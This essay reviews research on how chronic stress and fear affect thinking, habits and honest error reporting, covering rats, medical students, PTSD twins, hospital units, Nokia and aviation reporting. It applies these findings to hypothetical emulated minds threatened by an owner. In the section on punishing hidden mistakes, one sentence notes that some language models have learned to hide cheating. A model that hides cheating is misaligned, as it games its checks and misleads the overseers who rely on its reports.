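A neuron receives most of its signals through branches called dendrites, which are covered in tiny spines where other neurons connect. *Psychosocial Stress Reversibly Disrupts Prefrontal Processing and Attentional Control* (Liston, McEwen and Casey, 2009) summarises experiments in which researchers repeatedly restrained rats for 21 days. Dendrites in the rats' medial prefrontal cortex lose branches and spines, and some neurons lose up to a third of these connections. The rats then find it harder to shift their attention from one kind of feature to another, which depends on that region. They are no worse at a similarly difficult task that doesn't depend on it, in which the rewarded and unrewarded choices swap.

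The short-term impairment that Arnsten described occurs because chemicals temporarily weaken existing connections between neurons. Chronic stress removes some of these connections, so the impairment can continue when nothing frightening is happening.

Dendrites in the hippocampus shrink too, and memory for places suffers. Whether the neurons themselves survive matters because dendrites can grow back, but the adult brain replaces few lost neurons. *Stressing Out Decisions* (Dias Ferreira, 2012) cites evidence for and against neuron loss. In 1985, Sapolsky and colleagues reported that prolonged exposure to stress hormones left rats with fewer hippocampal neurons. In 1998, Nuno Sousa and colleagues found that rats under chronic unpredictable stress did not lose hippocampal neurons.

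In the amygdala, a region involved in fear, dendrites instead grow under chronic stress, and in rats they have stayed enlarged for weeks after the stress ended. Repeated restraint also makes rats learn new fears more easily. So an em that spent months under threat might become quicker to take fright as well as less flexible.

### Working from habit

A rat may press a lever because it wants the food it gets for pressing, or out of habit when it sees the lever. Psychologists distinguish the two by letting the rat eat its fill of that food and then giving it the lever. A rat that presses for the food will press less, while a rat acting from habit will keep pressing. Dias-Ferreira, Sousa and colleagues (2009), in *Chronic Stress Causes Frontostriatal Reorganization and Affects Decision-Making*, found that chronically stressed rats kept pressing. They also kept pressing when it no longer affected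 whether food came.

The stressed rats' brains had changed in a matching way. The medial prefrontal cortex had shrunk. In the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, the part that supports deliberate action had also shrunk, while the part that supports habits had grown. In later recordings from mice, Dias Ferreira found that activity in these circuits looked normal early in training and shifted towards the habit circuit only as training went on.

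*A dual-pathway architecture for stress to disrupt agency and promote habit* (Giovanniello, Paredes and colleagues, 2025) used much milder stress. Each stressed mouse experienced two stressors a day for 14 days, from a set of six that included damp bedding, a tilted cage, white noise and brief foot shocks. The stressed and unstressed mice then learned to press a lever for food pellets. The 22 unstressed mice pressed less after filling up on those pellets than after filling up on a different kind, while the 25 stressed mice pressed about as much either way.

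In a second experiment with 29 mice, the researchers made food equally likely whether or not the mice pressed. Unstressed mice pressed less the next day, but stressed mice did not.

The study also traced the effect to two pathways from the amygdala to the striatum. In unstressed mice, one pathway became active when a press earned food, and this activity helps an animal learn what its actions achieve. Stress eliminated this response and gradually activated the other pathway, which promotes habits. When the researchers used light to silence the first pathway in unstressed mice each time they earned food, those mice also did not press less for food they no longer wanted.

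An owner would have trouble noticing this kind of damage. The stressed mice learned to press as fast as the others and ate as much, and they showed no major signs of anxiety or depression in standard tests. The difference appeared only when the situation changed. A chronically stressed em might likewise keep up its usual output while it went on polishing a feature that customers no longer wanted. (Short-lived stress can also make people less responsive to a drop in an outcome's value, as *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* reports.)

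### Medical students before an exam

Liston and colleagues designed a human version of the rat experiments on attention. They tested 20 medical students who had spent four weeks preparing for a major exam, and 20 people of similar age and occupation who were under less stress. In each trial, people saw two moving discs of stripes, one red and one green. They had to choose the red disc if they saw the letter C, and the disc moving upwards if they saw M. Everyone was slower just after the rule changed, and the extra time measured how hard they found it to shift attention.

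The stressed students took longer to shift. The reported statistics imply an effect size of about 0.66, but with 40 people the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to about 1.3. The stressed students were not reliably slower otherwise, and they had no more trouble than the others when a new rule required them to reverse their usual response. This matches the results in rats. In brain scans, activity in the side of the stressed students' prefrontal cortex was less closely coordinated with other regions that control attention.

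Stress might not be the only cause, because a month of revision is also tiring. The two groups slept the same amount the night before the test, so lack of sleep is a less likely explanation, but mental fatigue could still have contributed.

Another small study, *Reduced Hedonic Valuation of Rewards and Unaffected Cognitive Regulation in Chronic Stress* (Ferreira, Veiga and colleagues, 2019), compared 15 chronically stressed students with 14 others. The stressed students valued rewards less, but they were no worse at deliberately changing how much they wanted something. Chronically stressed ems might therefore care less about bonuses that an owner offered alongside threats.

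### Burnout and childhood stress

There is more evidence on people whose stress has lasted for years. Patients with clinical burnout score a little over a third of a standard deviation below healthy people on tests of working memory and executive functions. This gap is larger than the average loss in working memory after acute stress, which is 0.20 standard deviations. But as with anxiety, depression could explain part of the gap, and poor concentration may have come before the burnout.

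PsyPost's *Childhood trauma is linked to lower cognitive flexibility in young adults* covers a recent meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment, which found small deficits in flexibility and inhibition but none in working memory. So chronic stress may impair different abilities than a shock or a humiliating interview does in the minutes afterward. However, maltreated children often grow up with other disadvantages, such as poverty, and children's brains are still developing. Ems copied from skilled adults would be past that stage.

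Results from brain scans of people with burnout are also mixed. *Burnout and the Brain*, a 2025 review, found that the prefrontal cortex differed in people with burnout, but whether it was more or less active depended on the task and on the stage of their careers. Only two of the groups it covered were scanned more than once. *Functional connectivity in burnout syndrome*, a 2025 study of brain waves, compared 49 employees with burnout and 49 without, and found less coordinated activity at the front of the brain in those with burnout. Like most such studies, it tested each person only once, so it cannot show whether the difference came before or after the burnout.

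### Did the stress shrink the brain?

The same problem affects the best-known finding about stress and the human brain, that people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) tend to have a smaller hippocampus. An analysis of 1,868 people confirmed the difference, according to *Trauma and posttraumatic stress disorder modulate polygenic predictors*. Trauma could have shrunk the hippocampus, as stress does in rats, or people born with a small one could be more likely to develop PTSD after a trauma.

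*Smaller hippocampal volume predicts pathologic vulnerability to psychological trauma* (Gilbertson, Shenton and colleagues, 2002) used identical twins to distinguish between these explanations. In each of 40 pairs, one brother had fought in Vietnam and the other had never been in combat. The veteran had PTSD in 17 pairs and had never had it in the other 23. If combat shrinks the hippocampus, a veteran with PTSD should have a smaller one than his brother, but if the hippocampus was already small before combat, both brothers should have a small one.

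| Pairs | Veteran's hippocampus | Brother's hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran has severe PTSD (12 pairs) | 6.66 ml | 6.75 ml |
| Veteran never had PTSD (23 pairs) | 7.41 ml | 7.25 ml |

The brothers who stayed at home had nearly the same hippocampal volumes as the veterans. In pairs where the veteran had PTSD, his symptoms were worse the smaller his brother's hippocampus was (*r* = −0.70). This suggests that the small hippocampus existed before the trauma and was due to genes or a shared childhood.

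The study is weaker evidence that trauma does no damage at all. The hippocampus was on average only 0.09 ml smaller in veterans with severe PTSD than in their brothers, but with 12 pairs, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 ml smaller to 0.4 ml larger. A loss of 0.6 ml would be as large as the difference between the two kinds of family. Combat clearly did not shrink the hippocampus much in veterans without PTSD, but their combat had been less than half as severe on the researchers' scale. The difference between the two kinds of family also appeared only when Gilbertson and colleagues left out the milder cases of PTSD.

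The same laboratory later confirmed the result, according to *Neuroimaging Correlates of Resilience to Traumatic Events*. Another twin study, *The relationship between Hippocampal asymmetry and working memory processing in combat-related PTSD*, concluded that a small hippocampus may reflect both inherited vulnerability and damage from trauma. Evidence from monkeys supports inherited vulnerability. *Increased stressor‐evoked cardiovascular reactivity is associated with reduced amygdala and hippocampus volume* describes an experiment in which genes accounted for 54% of the variation in hippocampus size, while differences in conditions after birth had no effect. Monkeys with a small hippocampus also released more cortisol under social stress.

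The same difficulty arises with brain scans of workers. *Long-Term Occupational Stress Is Associated with Regional Reductions in Brain Tissue Volumes* found that some brain regions were smaller in people under prolonged stress at work. The researchers thought stress was the probable cause but acknowledged that one round of scans could not prove it. Their results also don't match the findings in rats very well. People with higher stress scores had a smaller putamen, which includes the human counterpart of the habit region that grew in stressed rats.

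If vulnerability comes first, copying people who withstand stress well would reduce the harm. But even a resilient worker could develop habits like the rats' without any sign of PTSD.

### What recovers

The rats in the 2009 experiment adapted their behaviour again after four weeks without stress (MindBlog, *Chronic stress dials the brain from adaptive to habitual behaviors*, 2009). The damage to prefrontal dendrites in restrained rats is also reversible within four weeks. In mice, Giovanniello and colleagues restored flexible behaviour after stress without waiting for recovery, by activating the first amygdala pathway with light when a press earned food.

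Liston and colleagues tested 15 of their stressed students again a month after the exam. These students now shifted attention as fast as the comparison group, which makes it less likely that they had always been slower. Most of the altered coordination in their brains had also disappeared, though it remained in one region at the underside of the prefrontal cortex. The researchers excluded students who still felt highly stressed, so the result shows that people can recover once they feel better, but not that a month is enough for everyone. *Stress-induced changes in human decision-making are reversible* (Soares, Sampaio and colleagues, 2012) also found recovery in people who had been through prolonged stress.

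Recovery from burnout can take much longer. In one group of patients with stress-related exhaustion, working memory and attention were still impaired after three years. *Burnout and the Brain* describes another group in which the outer layer of the brain regained thickness over a year and a half of therapy. Recovery may be slower because patients with burnout have usually been under strain for far longer than a month. However, nobody has measured how recovery time grows with the duration of stress.

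### The price of keeping up a threat

In the earlier example, a threat raised effort by 20% and cut capacity by 10%, so output rose by 8%. Suppose chronic stress then lowers capacity by one further percentage point a week. After about 7 weeks, the em produces less each day than it would have without the threat. Its total output stays higher until about week 13, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. These figures are invented, but they illustrate another reason for an owner to distrust a short trial of copies.

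If an em needed four weeks of rest after every four weeks of threat, it would work half the time, so the threat would have to double the em's output in the working weeks to match what it would produce without threats. Ems might recover faster, since the experiments with rats and students did not look for the shortest recovery period that would work.

An owner might instead try to prevent the damage in software, much as the experimenters reversed it in mice with light. For example, an emulation could leave out the slow effects of cortisol on dendrites. But an em has to change its connections to learn, so the owner would need to know which changes to block. Blocking them would not stop the em from worrying about its next evaluation. An em that knows the threat will resume on Monday may also spend its weekend off dreading it.

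## What does fear do to performance and error reporting at work?

Chronic stress can make a worker worse at the job. Fear can also damage the work of people who are not afraid. For example, an engineer who expects punishment may report a failing test as a passing one. Her manager has no reason to doubt her, so he releases the program and moves the testers to another project. When customers complain, he looks for the fault in the wrong place because the records show that the tests passed.

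This kind of harm is difficult to study, because a well-hidden error does not appear in the records that a researcher would count.

### The hospital units with the most recorded errors

In the 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson tested whether better-led hospital units made fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper of the same name. For six months, trained investigators recorded drug errors in eight units by reading patients' charts, visiting the wards and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson also surveyed the staff about their units.

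She found the opposite of what she expected. Units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching had more recorded errors (*r* = 0.74), and differences in how ill the patients were did not explain it. Edmondson concluded that the number of recorded errors depends on two things:

$$\text{recorded errors} = \text{errors made} \times \text{share that come to light}$$

If one hospital unit makes 20 errors a month and records 80% of them, and another makes 40 and records only 20%, the first will have 16 errors on record and the second 8. A director who punished the unit with more recorded errors would punish the safer unit and teach its staff to report less.

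Several details support her explanation. The manager's coaching correlated strongly with errors known only from voluntary reports (*r* = 0.79), but much more weakly with errors that also turned up in the charts (*r* = 0.31). Coaching was unrelated to harmful drug reactions that did not involve human error. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

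With only eight units, though, the true correlation between coaching and recorded errors could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.95. The survey item closest to fear of punishment, about whether the unit held mistakes against people, had a weaker link with recorded errors, and that link could be due to chance. The study also could not show that open units actually made fewer errors, as Edmondson acknowledged.

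Hospitals also fail to learn from problems for reasons other than fear. In a later study of nine hospitals, researchers watched 26 nurses and saw nearly one failure per nurse per hour, mostly problems such as missing supplies. The nurses used a quick fix for 93% of these failures and didn't tell anyone who could keep them from happening again. They were short of time, and many thought asking for help was a sign of weakness. An owner who stopped threatening ems would still have to give them time to report problems.

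### Psychological safety in teams

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) took the term "psychological safety" from 1960s research on organisational change and applied it to whole teams. Edmondson used it to mean a team's shared belief that nobody will punish its members for admitting errors or asking questions. She did not mean that the team tolerates any behaviour or that everyone is always cheerful.

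Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company about how psychologically safe members felt and how often they sought feedback, discussed errors and tried new methods. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the differences between teams in this learning behaviour when members rated both, but only about a third when outside observers rated the behaviour. The higher figure may be inflated, because people who like their team may give it good marks for everything. Teams that did more of this learning also got better performance ratings from the people who used their work. After accounting for learning behaviour, Edmondson found no clear further link between psychological safety and performance. This fits the idea that safety helps mainly by getting people to talk about problems.

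Researchers have since pooled dozens of studies of psychological safety. The table shows average correlations, corrected for imprecise measurement:

| Outcome | Individual workers | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The correlation of 0.43 for individual performance is probably too high. It comes largely from studies in which someone rated the worker's performance, and the correlation was only 0.07 in studies that measured performance objectively. The correlation was also higher in published studies (0.54) than in unpublished ones (0.19), so journals may have favoured stronger results. The evidence that workers who feel safe share more information is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they get more done.

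Researchers also have little agreement on how to measure psychological safety. Across 217 studies, people's answers to different questions on the same scale were fairly consistent on average, but the consistency varied a great deal between studies. Even a consistent questionnaire may underestimate fear, because workers who are afraid to admit mistakes may also be afraid to report their fear.

### Nokia's phones were always nearly ready

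Nokia's share of the world's smartphone sales fell from about half in 2007 to about a third in 2010. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, carried out 76 interviews with Nokia's managers and engineers and with outside experts to explain this decline. Nokia's leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and the chief executive raised touch screens at every executive meeting.

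Top managers feared rivals and investors, so they demanded new phones quickly. Middle managers were mostly afraid of their bosses and of colleagues in other units. They described a chairman who shouted at people "at the top of his lungs" and another executive who pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Many believed that admitting the phone software was behind schedule would cost them their budget or their job. One recalled a supervisor telling him to move the points on a chart to make the results look better. Another said his unit kept quiet about a delay because it expected a different unit to admit one first.

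A top manager explained how these reports led to bad decisions. Phones came out one or two years late, but people in meetings always said they were one or two months from completion. Improvements that would take six months therefore looked like a long delay, and nobody started them. Engineers kept patching Symbian, Nokia's ageing operating system, to get the next phone out. The company's first touch-screen phone was about 18 months late, long enough for three consecutive six-month improvements. In 2009 Nokia launched the N97 to beat the iPhone, and a top manager said the N97's poor quality came as a surprise.

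Some managers hid problems even though they expected to suffer more for it later. One compared this to putting off a visit to the dentist. An owner therefore can't assume that an em will report a fault early just because doing so is in its long-term interest.

The few middle managers who spoke up had less to lose. One, who had made important inventions and earned millions of euros, confronted his bosses directly, but they sidelined him. An em that faced horrible pain and could not quit would have far more to lose than anyone at Nokia.

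Fear of competitors seems to have been less harmful at Nokia than fear of the boss. Middle managers had little fear of Apple, partly because Nokia's leaders played down the iPhone in public to protect sales and morale. Vuori and Huy tentatively suggest that middle managers might have been more honest if they had feared rivals more and their superiors less. An owner could warn ems about a real danger to the business without threatening an em that reports bad news.

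The effect of fear also depends on whether the boss can check what people say. Steve Jobs frightened his staff at Apple too, but Vuori and Huy point out that he understood the iPhone well enough to be hard to mislead. Nokia's top managers admitted they were not software experts. An em's owner could record everything the em did, which Jobs could not do with his staff, but would still have to understand the work to notice a misleading report.

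The interviews took place two or more years after the events, and managers of a failed project may prefer to blame a frightening boss. Vuori and Huy checked their account against documents from the time, including a 2007 news article about fear among Nokia's staff. They also sent their findings to 331 former managers. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main points. This is fairly good evidence that fear kept people quiet, but it can't show how much of Nokia's decline resulted from their silence, and Vuori and Huy do not claim that fear was the only cause.

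*Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) describes research on how Nokia changed its strategy between 2007 and 2013. According to this research, the board increased trust by enforcing new rules for its conversations with top managers. The board also had people develop many options instead of a single plan, so that they would be less attached to the existing strategy.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

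On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach to the airport and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots, asked pilots to report their mistakes. Many were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA arranged for the space agency NASA to collect the reports instead, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

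If a pilot sends a report within ten days and the FAA finds out about the violation in another way, it will also generally waive the fine or suspension. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or mistakes that reveal incompetence, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. Reports have grown from roughly 400 a month in the early years to about 2,000 a week, and the total now exceeds two million.

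Some of that growth must come from more air traffic and easier ways to file. We also can't tell from the number of reports whether flying became safer, for the same reason that Edmondson could not tell which hospital units made fewer errors. But the number does show that skilled workers will admit mistakes in large numbers when it is safe to do so.

This system still includes the threat of punishment. Filing a report can prevent a suspension, which gives pilots an incentive that psychologists would call negative reinforcement. Caplan could reasonably say that this is a good use of aversive motivation, since the threat is directed at failing to report errors rather than at making them.

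Honest reports may also be easier to get in aviation than in an office. Vuori and Huy note that misleading a colleague on a flight deck has immediate consequences, whereas a lie in a business can go unnoticed for months.

### Demanding jobs and jobs full of obstacles

Research on stress and job performance covers many pressures besides fear of a boss. *A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) combined 169 samples with 35,265 employees. All seven stressors it examined were associated with worse performance on average. The links were strongest for unclear duties and constraints that get in the way of the job. Job insecurity, the closest of the seven to a threat of punishment, had a weaker link than either.

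In *A Meta-Analytic Test of the Challenge Stressor–Hindrance Stressor Framework*, LePine, Podsakoff and LePine (2005) separated challenge stressors, such as a heavy workload, from hindrance stressors, such as red tape and office politics. Challenge stressors were associated with slightly better performance (*r* = 0.12) and hindrance stressors with worse performance (*r* = −0.20). Both were associated with more strain, such as anxiety and exhaustion.

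They explained the difference by motivation. People facing a challenge expect that more effort will get them through it and bring something they value. People facing an obstacle often think no reasonable amount of effort will be enough. Multiplying the links in their statistical model gives a rough estimate of how much each type of stressor affects performance through strain and through motivation:

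| Type of stressor | Through strain | Through motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 0.23 × −0.18 = −0.04 | 0.22 × 0.39 = +0.09 |
| Hindrance | 0.50 × −0.18 = −0.09 | −0.19 × 0.39 = −0.07 |

For challenges, the gain from motivation is about twice the loss from strain. On this account, the same threat could have different effects in different jobs. An em that packs virtual boxes may see its quota as a challenge if it knows that effort will be enough to meet it, while an em whose research depends partly on luck may see its quota as an obstacle.

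The line between challenges and hindrances is not clear-cut. LePine and colleagues counted "role overload", having more to do than one can manage, as a hindrance, but Sacramento, Fay and West (2013), in *Workplace duties or opportunities?*, treat it as a challenge. They note that its link with performance ranged from −0.38 to +0.22 in the analysis by Gilboa and colleagues, so too much work evidently helps in some workplaces and hurts in others.

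Sacramento and colleagues thought the difference might depend on whether people focus on pursuing gains or on preventing losses, which Higgins called promotion focus and prevention focus. They gave 75 students insight puzzles with high or low demands. High demands helped students with a strong promotion focus but not those with a prevention focus. They found a similar pattern among research and development staff. If this holds for ems, an owner who adds a threat to a hard problem may lose the benefit the hard problem would otherwise bring.

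### Keeping standards without punishing honesty

None of these workplace studies randomly assigned people to frightening or kind bosses. Lean Blog's *Ten Psychological Safety Outcomes, and What They Do and Don't Prove* (2026) points out that a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in an outcome. It adds that successful teams may find it easier to be candid because they are under less pressure, and that a competent manager could produce both candour and success.

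Another objection is that people work less carefully if poor work has no consequences. The management professor Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2023) that a "no bad ideas" culture might lead workers to think there are none. *The limits of psychological safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) reported five studies in which very high psychological safety seemed to harm routine work unless the team also held its members accountable.

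The evidence that too much psychological safety lowers performance is weak, according to Psych Safety's *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, a critique by a training firm with an obvious interest in the subject. In the three studies that give enough detail, performance started to fall only among the 3% or fewer of workers or teams that felt safest. The predicted effect of accountability appeared in only one of four tests. The critique gives more weight to results from a retail chain, where more safety went with worse service and lower productivity in shops with little accountability. It concludes that too much safety might be harmful, but that nobody has shown this yet. Sanner and Bunderson, in *When feeling safe isn't enough*, argue that the benefit of psychological safety depends on the kind of task.

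Even if workers need consequences, an employer can punish carelessness or concealment without punishing honest reports, much as the FAA does. Hannes Leroy, who led a survey of 54 Belgian nursing teams, argued that a safe hospital must both insist on its safety rules and respond constructively to errors, according to Infection Control Today. Someone must also act on the reports. Nokia's bosses, for example, heard some honest warnings and ignored them. In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) analysed 412 incidents and found that they were less severe when people listened to safety concerns.

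Caplan might prefer to keep punishing mistakes and punish hidden ones more. Suppose an owner discovers one hidden mistake in ten, and the penalty is 100 units of pain whether or not the em confesses. An em that confesses receives 100 units, while one that hides its mistake can expect 10 on average. To make confession the better choice, the owner would have to punish hidden mistakes more than ten times as severely as admitted ones, which is hard if the penalty for an ordinary mistake is already horrible pain. Better monitoring would reduce the ratio, but it might also teach ems to hide mistakes more skilfully, as some language models have learned to hide cheating. An em that would suffer for any mistake it found could also avoid having anything to confess by not looking for mistakes.

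## Is narrowed thinking under threat a useful tradeoff or an accident of biology?

Some researchers think narrowed thinking under threat may be sensible, just as an em may be acting sensibly when it hides a mistake to escape punishment, however much this harms its owner. Deliberation takes time, and someone in danger may do better to act on a rough guess than to reach the right answer too late. Other researchers attribute the decline in thinking to hormones and brain circuits that evolved for responding to predators, and that a designed mind might not need.

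Hanson's claim that fear makes ems less productive depends on which view is closer to the truth. An owner could try to edit narrowed thinking out of an em if it is an accident of biology, but not if it is a tradeoff that any mind would face.

### When false alarms pay

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why a good defence system goes off too often. Suppose an animal hears a noise that could be a lion. Running away costs it 100 calories, and failing to run from a real lion costs it 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever

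$$P(\text{lion}) > \frac{\text{cost of running}}{\text{cost of an attack}} = \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 1\%$$

If the chance of a lion is 5%, an animal that stays put loses 500 calories on average, five times what it would burn by running. It should run even when the chance is barely above 1%, although there will be no lion about 99 times out of 100. Nesse regards panic attacks as false alarms of this kind.

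Better information would reduce the false alarms, but gathering it takes time. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* repeats Nesse's example of an impala that hears a noise too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be definitely a lion. If the impala goes to look, it may find out too late to escape.

The calculation favours running because running takes little effort and prevents the harm. Neither may be true of an em's fear response. Suppose a message about tonight's quota makes an em drop the problem it is working on, and it needs an hour to get back to where it was. Suppose it would give up 100 hours to avoid the punishment. If dropping everything always prevented the punishment, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of punishment was above 1%. If it worked only one time in ten, the chance would have to be above 10%.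 But if the em can avoid the punishment only by solving the problem, dropping the problem makes things worse, however likely the punishment is.

### Less control, more vigilance

Hermans, van Marle and colleagues, in *Stress-Related Noradrenergic Activity Prompts Large-Scale Neural Network Reconfiguration*, saw changes across whole networks of brain regions when people had a frightening experience. They attributed these changes to noradrenaline, the chemical that also disrupts working memory at high levels. Hermans, Henckens and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic adaptation of large-scale brain networks in response to acute stressors*, later proposed that stress shifts resources from the executive control network to the salience network, which responds to whatever seems urgent. They proposed that this shift reverses when the stress subsides, which calms the emotions and improves thinking that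 helps in the long run.

On this model, narrowed thinking is the first half of a useful cycle. An em with a daily quota might never reach the second half, because the next threat begins as soon as the last one ends. *How the Acute Psychosocial Stress Response Ends*, a 2026 review, similarly says that a brain state that helps people detect a threat may become a disadvantage if it outlasts the threat.

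### From planning to habit

A simpler way of choosing could also save time in an emergency. Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, adapted the food test for habits in rats to check whether stress makes people choose by habit. Some students held a hand in ice water while a stranger watched and a camera recorded them, while others held a hand in warm water with nobody watching. They then spent half an hour choosing between symbols on a screen, one of which often brought a sip of chocolate milk and another a sip of orange juice.

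Next, the students ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more. When they returned to the symbols, the unstressed students chose the one for the unwanted food less often, but the stressed students kept choosing it. The stressed students also knew less about which symbol brought which drink.

*Stress and multiple memory systems* (Schwabe and Wolf, 2013), a review, argues that this shift toward habit is generally useful because habits take less thought, which prevents hesitation and leaves more capacity for dealing with the danger. It describes stressed mice that could find their way either by a single landmark or by the layout of their surroundings. Those that switched to the landmark did as well as unstressed mice, while those that kept using the layout did much worse.

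In *Mineralocorticoid Receptor Blockade Prevents Stress-Induced Modulation of Multiple Memory Systems*, Schwabe, Tegenthoff and colleagues (2013) had 75 people learn to predict rain or sunshine from a set of cards. Stress made people rely more on the habit system without making their predictions less accurate. Stressed people who took a drug that blocks one of cortisol's receptors did not make this switch, and they predicted worse than every other group. The drug did not impair the predictions of unstressed people.

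This is good evidence that the switch helps, but not that the original impairment does. With or without the drug, stressed people could explain less about the task, and their hippocampus was less active. The switch helps in the way that limping helps someone with a sprained ankle, who would still be better off without the sprain. An owner who edited out the switch but left the impairment would make the em worse.

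It is also uncertain how often brief stress pushes people towards habit. In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated the food experiment with 80 people and ran a variant, in which the stress came later, with another 95. Stressed people again kept choosing the unwanted food, but so did unstressed people, so there was no flexible behaviour for stress to disrupt. This may be because a large helping of pudding or oranges put people off both drinks.

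Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, used a different test, which is closer to an em's situation because some of the habits served to avoid a loss. They trained 129 people to press particular keys to win points or avoid losing them, then gave them a new goal that sometimes required the opposite key. The old habits interfered no more in stressed people than in others, whether they had won points or prevented losses. The experiment was probably large enough to detect even a small effect. However, each loss was worth only a cent, and the stress came from a separate ordeal. There is stronger evidence that long-lasting stress produces habits in rats and mice.

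### What harsh childhoods may teach

If stress adapts a mind to danger, it should improve some abilities as well as impair others. Researchers who look for such improvements in people from harsh backgrounds call them "hidden talents". *Math items about real-world content lower test-scores of students* cites studies in which children who had seen a lot of violence noticed angry faces faster and more accurately than other children. It also describes the evidence for most hidden talents as limited or mixed.

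*Linking deprivation in early childhood with academic performance in middle adolescence* reports that Nigerian youths in institutions and foster families did better on a working memory task than youths who had not been deprived, and about as well on tests of switching and inhibition. In an American study of 201 mothers and children, a harsh environment at age two predicted worse visual problem solving at age four but better problem solving when there was a reward.

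These findings make it harder to treat every effect of adversity as damage. But they concern abilities that develop over years of childhood, whereas an owner would be threatening copies of adults. And an em that became quicker to notice anger might get better at watching its owner but no better at finding faults in a program.

### A defence against tigers

Amy Arnsten, whose work on the prefrontal cortex explains how stress disrupts working memory, has the best-known account of why thinking narrows under threat. As Government Executive (2014) describes it, an ancestor who met a sabre-toothed tiger or a forest fire had to decide in a split second, so the brain disconnects the prefrontal cortex in danger and reconnects it afterwards. Today, much milder stressors can set off the same mechanism. Arnsten (2009) wrote in *Stress signalling pathways that impair prefrontal cortex structure and function*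 that even quite mild stress can cause a rapid and dramatic loss of prefrontal abilities if people cannot control it. "Dramatic" seems too strong for the small average loss of working memory in laboratory experiments.

Arnsten agrees with the first view that the response was useful against tigers. The mismatch arises when it is used against slow, symbolic threats. Running or freezing may help in a tiger attack, which is over in minutes, but an em faces a numerical quota every day and can meet it only by thinking.

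If the mechanism is no longer useful, blocking it should restore flexible thinking without doing much harm. In *Preventing the Stress-Induced Shift from Goal-Directed to Habit Action*, Schwabe, Höffken and colleagues (2011) gave people propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, before the ice water and the food experiment. Stressed people who had taken a placebo kept choosing the unwanted food. Those who had taken propranolol chose as flexibly as unstressed people and learned the task just as well. Yet they found the ice water as painful and stressful as the placebo group did, and their cortisol rose as much.

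It may be possible to hurt a mind without making it rigid, which is roughly what Caplan's owner would want. But the result came from only 70 people, and it relies on the same food experiment that Smeets and colleagues failed to replicate. The drug that blocked a cortisol receptor is another reason for caution, because it prevented a shift towards habit but made stressed people worse at their task.

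### Plans that begin with a loss

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) suggests that some narrowing has little to do with hormones. In the experiment, 46 people planned routes between six boxes on a screen. At each box, they pressed one of two keys, which took them to another box and won or lost them a known number of points. They had to find the best route of two to eight moves. Most moves won or lost 20 points, but some won 140 and others brought a large loss, which was 140, 100 or 70 points depending on which of three groups the person was in.

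In one three-move problem, a route that began with the large loss then gained 120 points over the other two moves. The best route that avoided the large loss ended 20 points down.

| Large loss | Total for the route that begins with it | Best total without it | Cost of ignoring the first route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 | +20 | −20 | 40 |
| 70 | +50 | −20 | 70 |

In three-move problems, people could find the better route when it passed through a loss to reach a larger reward. But they tended to miss it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move plan.

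To explain the misses, Huys and colleagues compared mathematical models of how people plan. The successful ones included "pruning", in which people stop examining a plan as soon as it reaches a large loss. Suppose someone stops at the 70-point loss four times out of five. On average, that person counts only a fifth of the 120 points that follow, so the route seems worth −70 + (0.2 × 120) = −46, which is worse than the route that loses 20.

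Dislike of losses alone does not explain people's choices. They weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as large gains, but counting the loss of 70 as a loss of 98 would still leave the route worth +22 to someone who looked at the whole plan. Even after allowing for this dislike, the models still had to include pruning to account for the choices. Of the 46 people, 40 were more likely to stop after a large loss than elsewhere.

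People pruned about as much whether or not pruning lost them points. Huys and colleagues therefore think pruning is a reflex like conditioned suppression, except that it stops a line of thought instead of a movement.

People in these experiments pruned without being frightened, and they did not need to be depressed either. Huys and colleagues had found more pruning in people with mild symptoms of depression, but Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) found no such link in *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*. The 30 depressed and 31 healthy participants pruned about equally, and anxiety made no difference. Terror might still make people prune more.

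### Why any planner has to skip something

An eight-move plan with two choices at each move can take 256 forms. A chess player with 30 choices at each move faces 810,000 possible four-move sequences. No brain or computer with limited time can examine them all.

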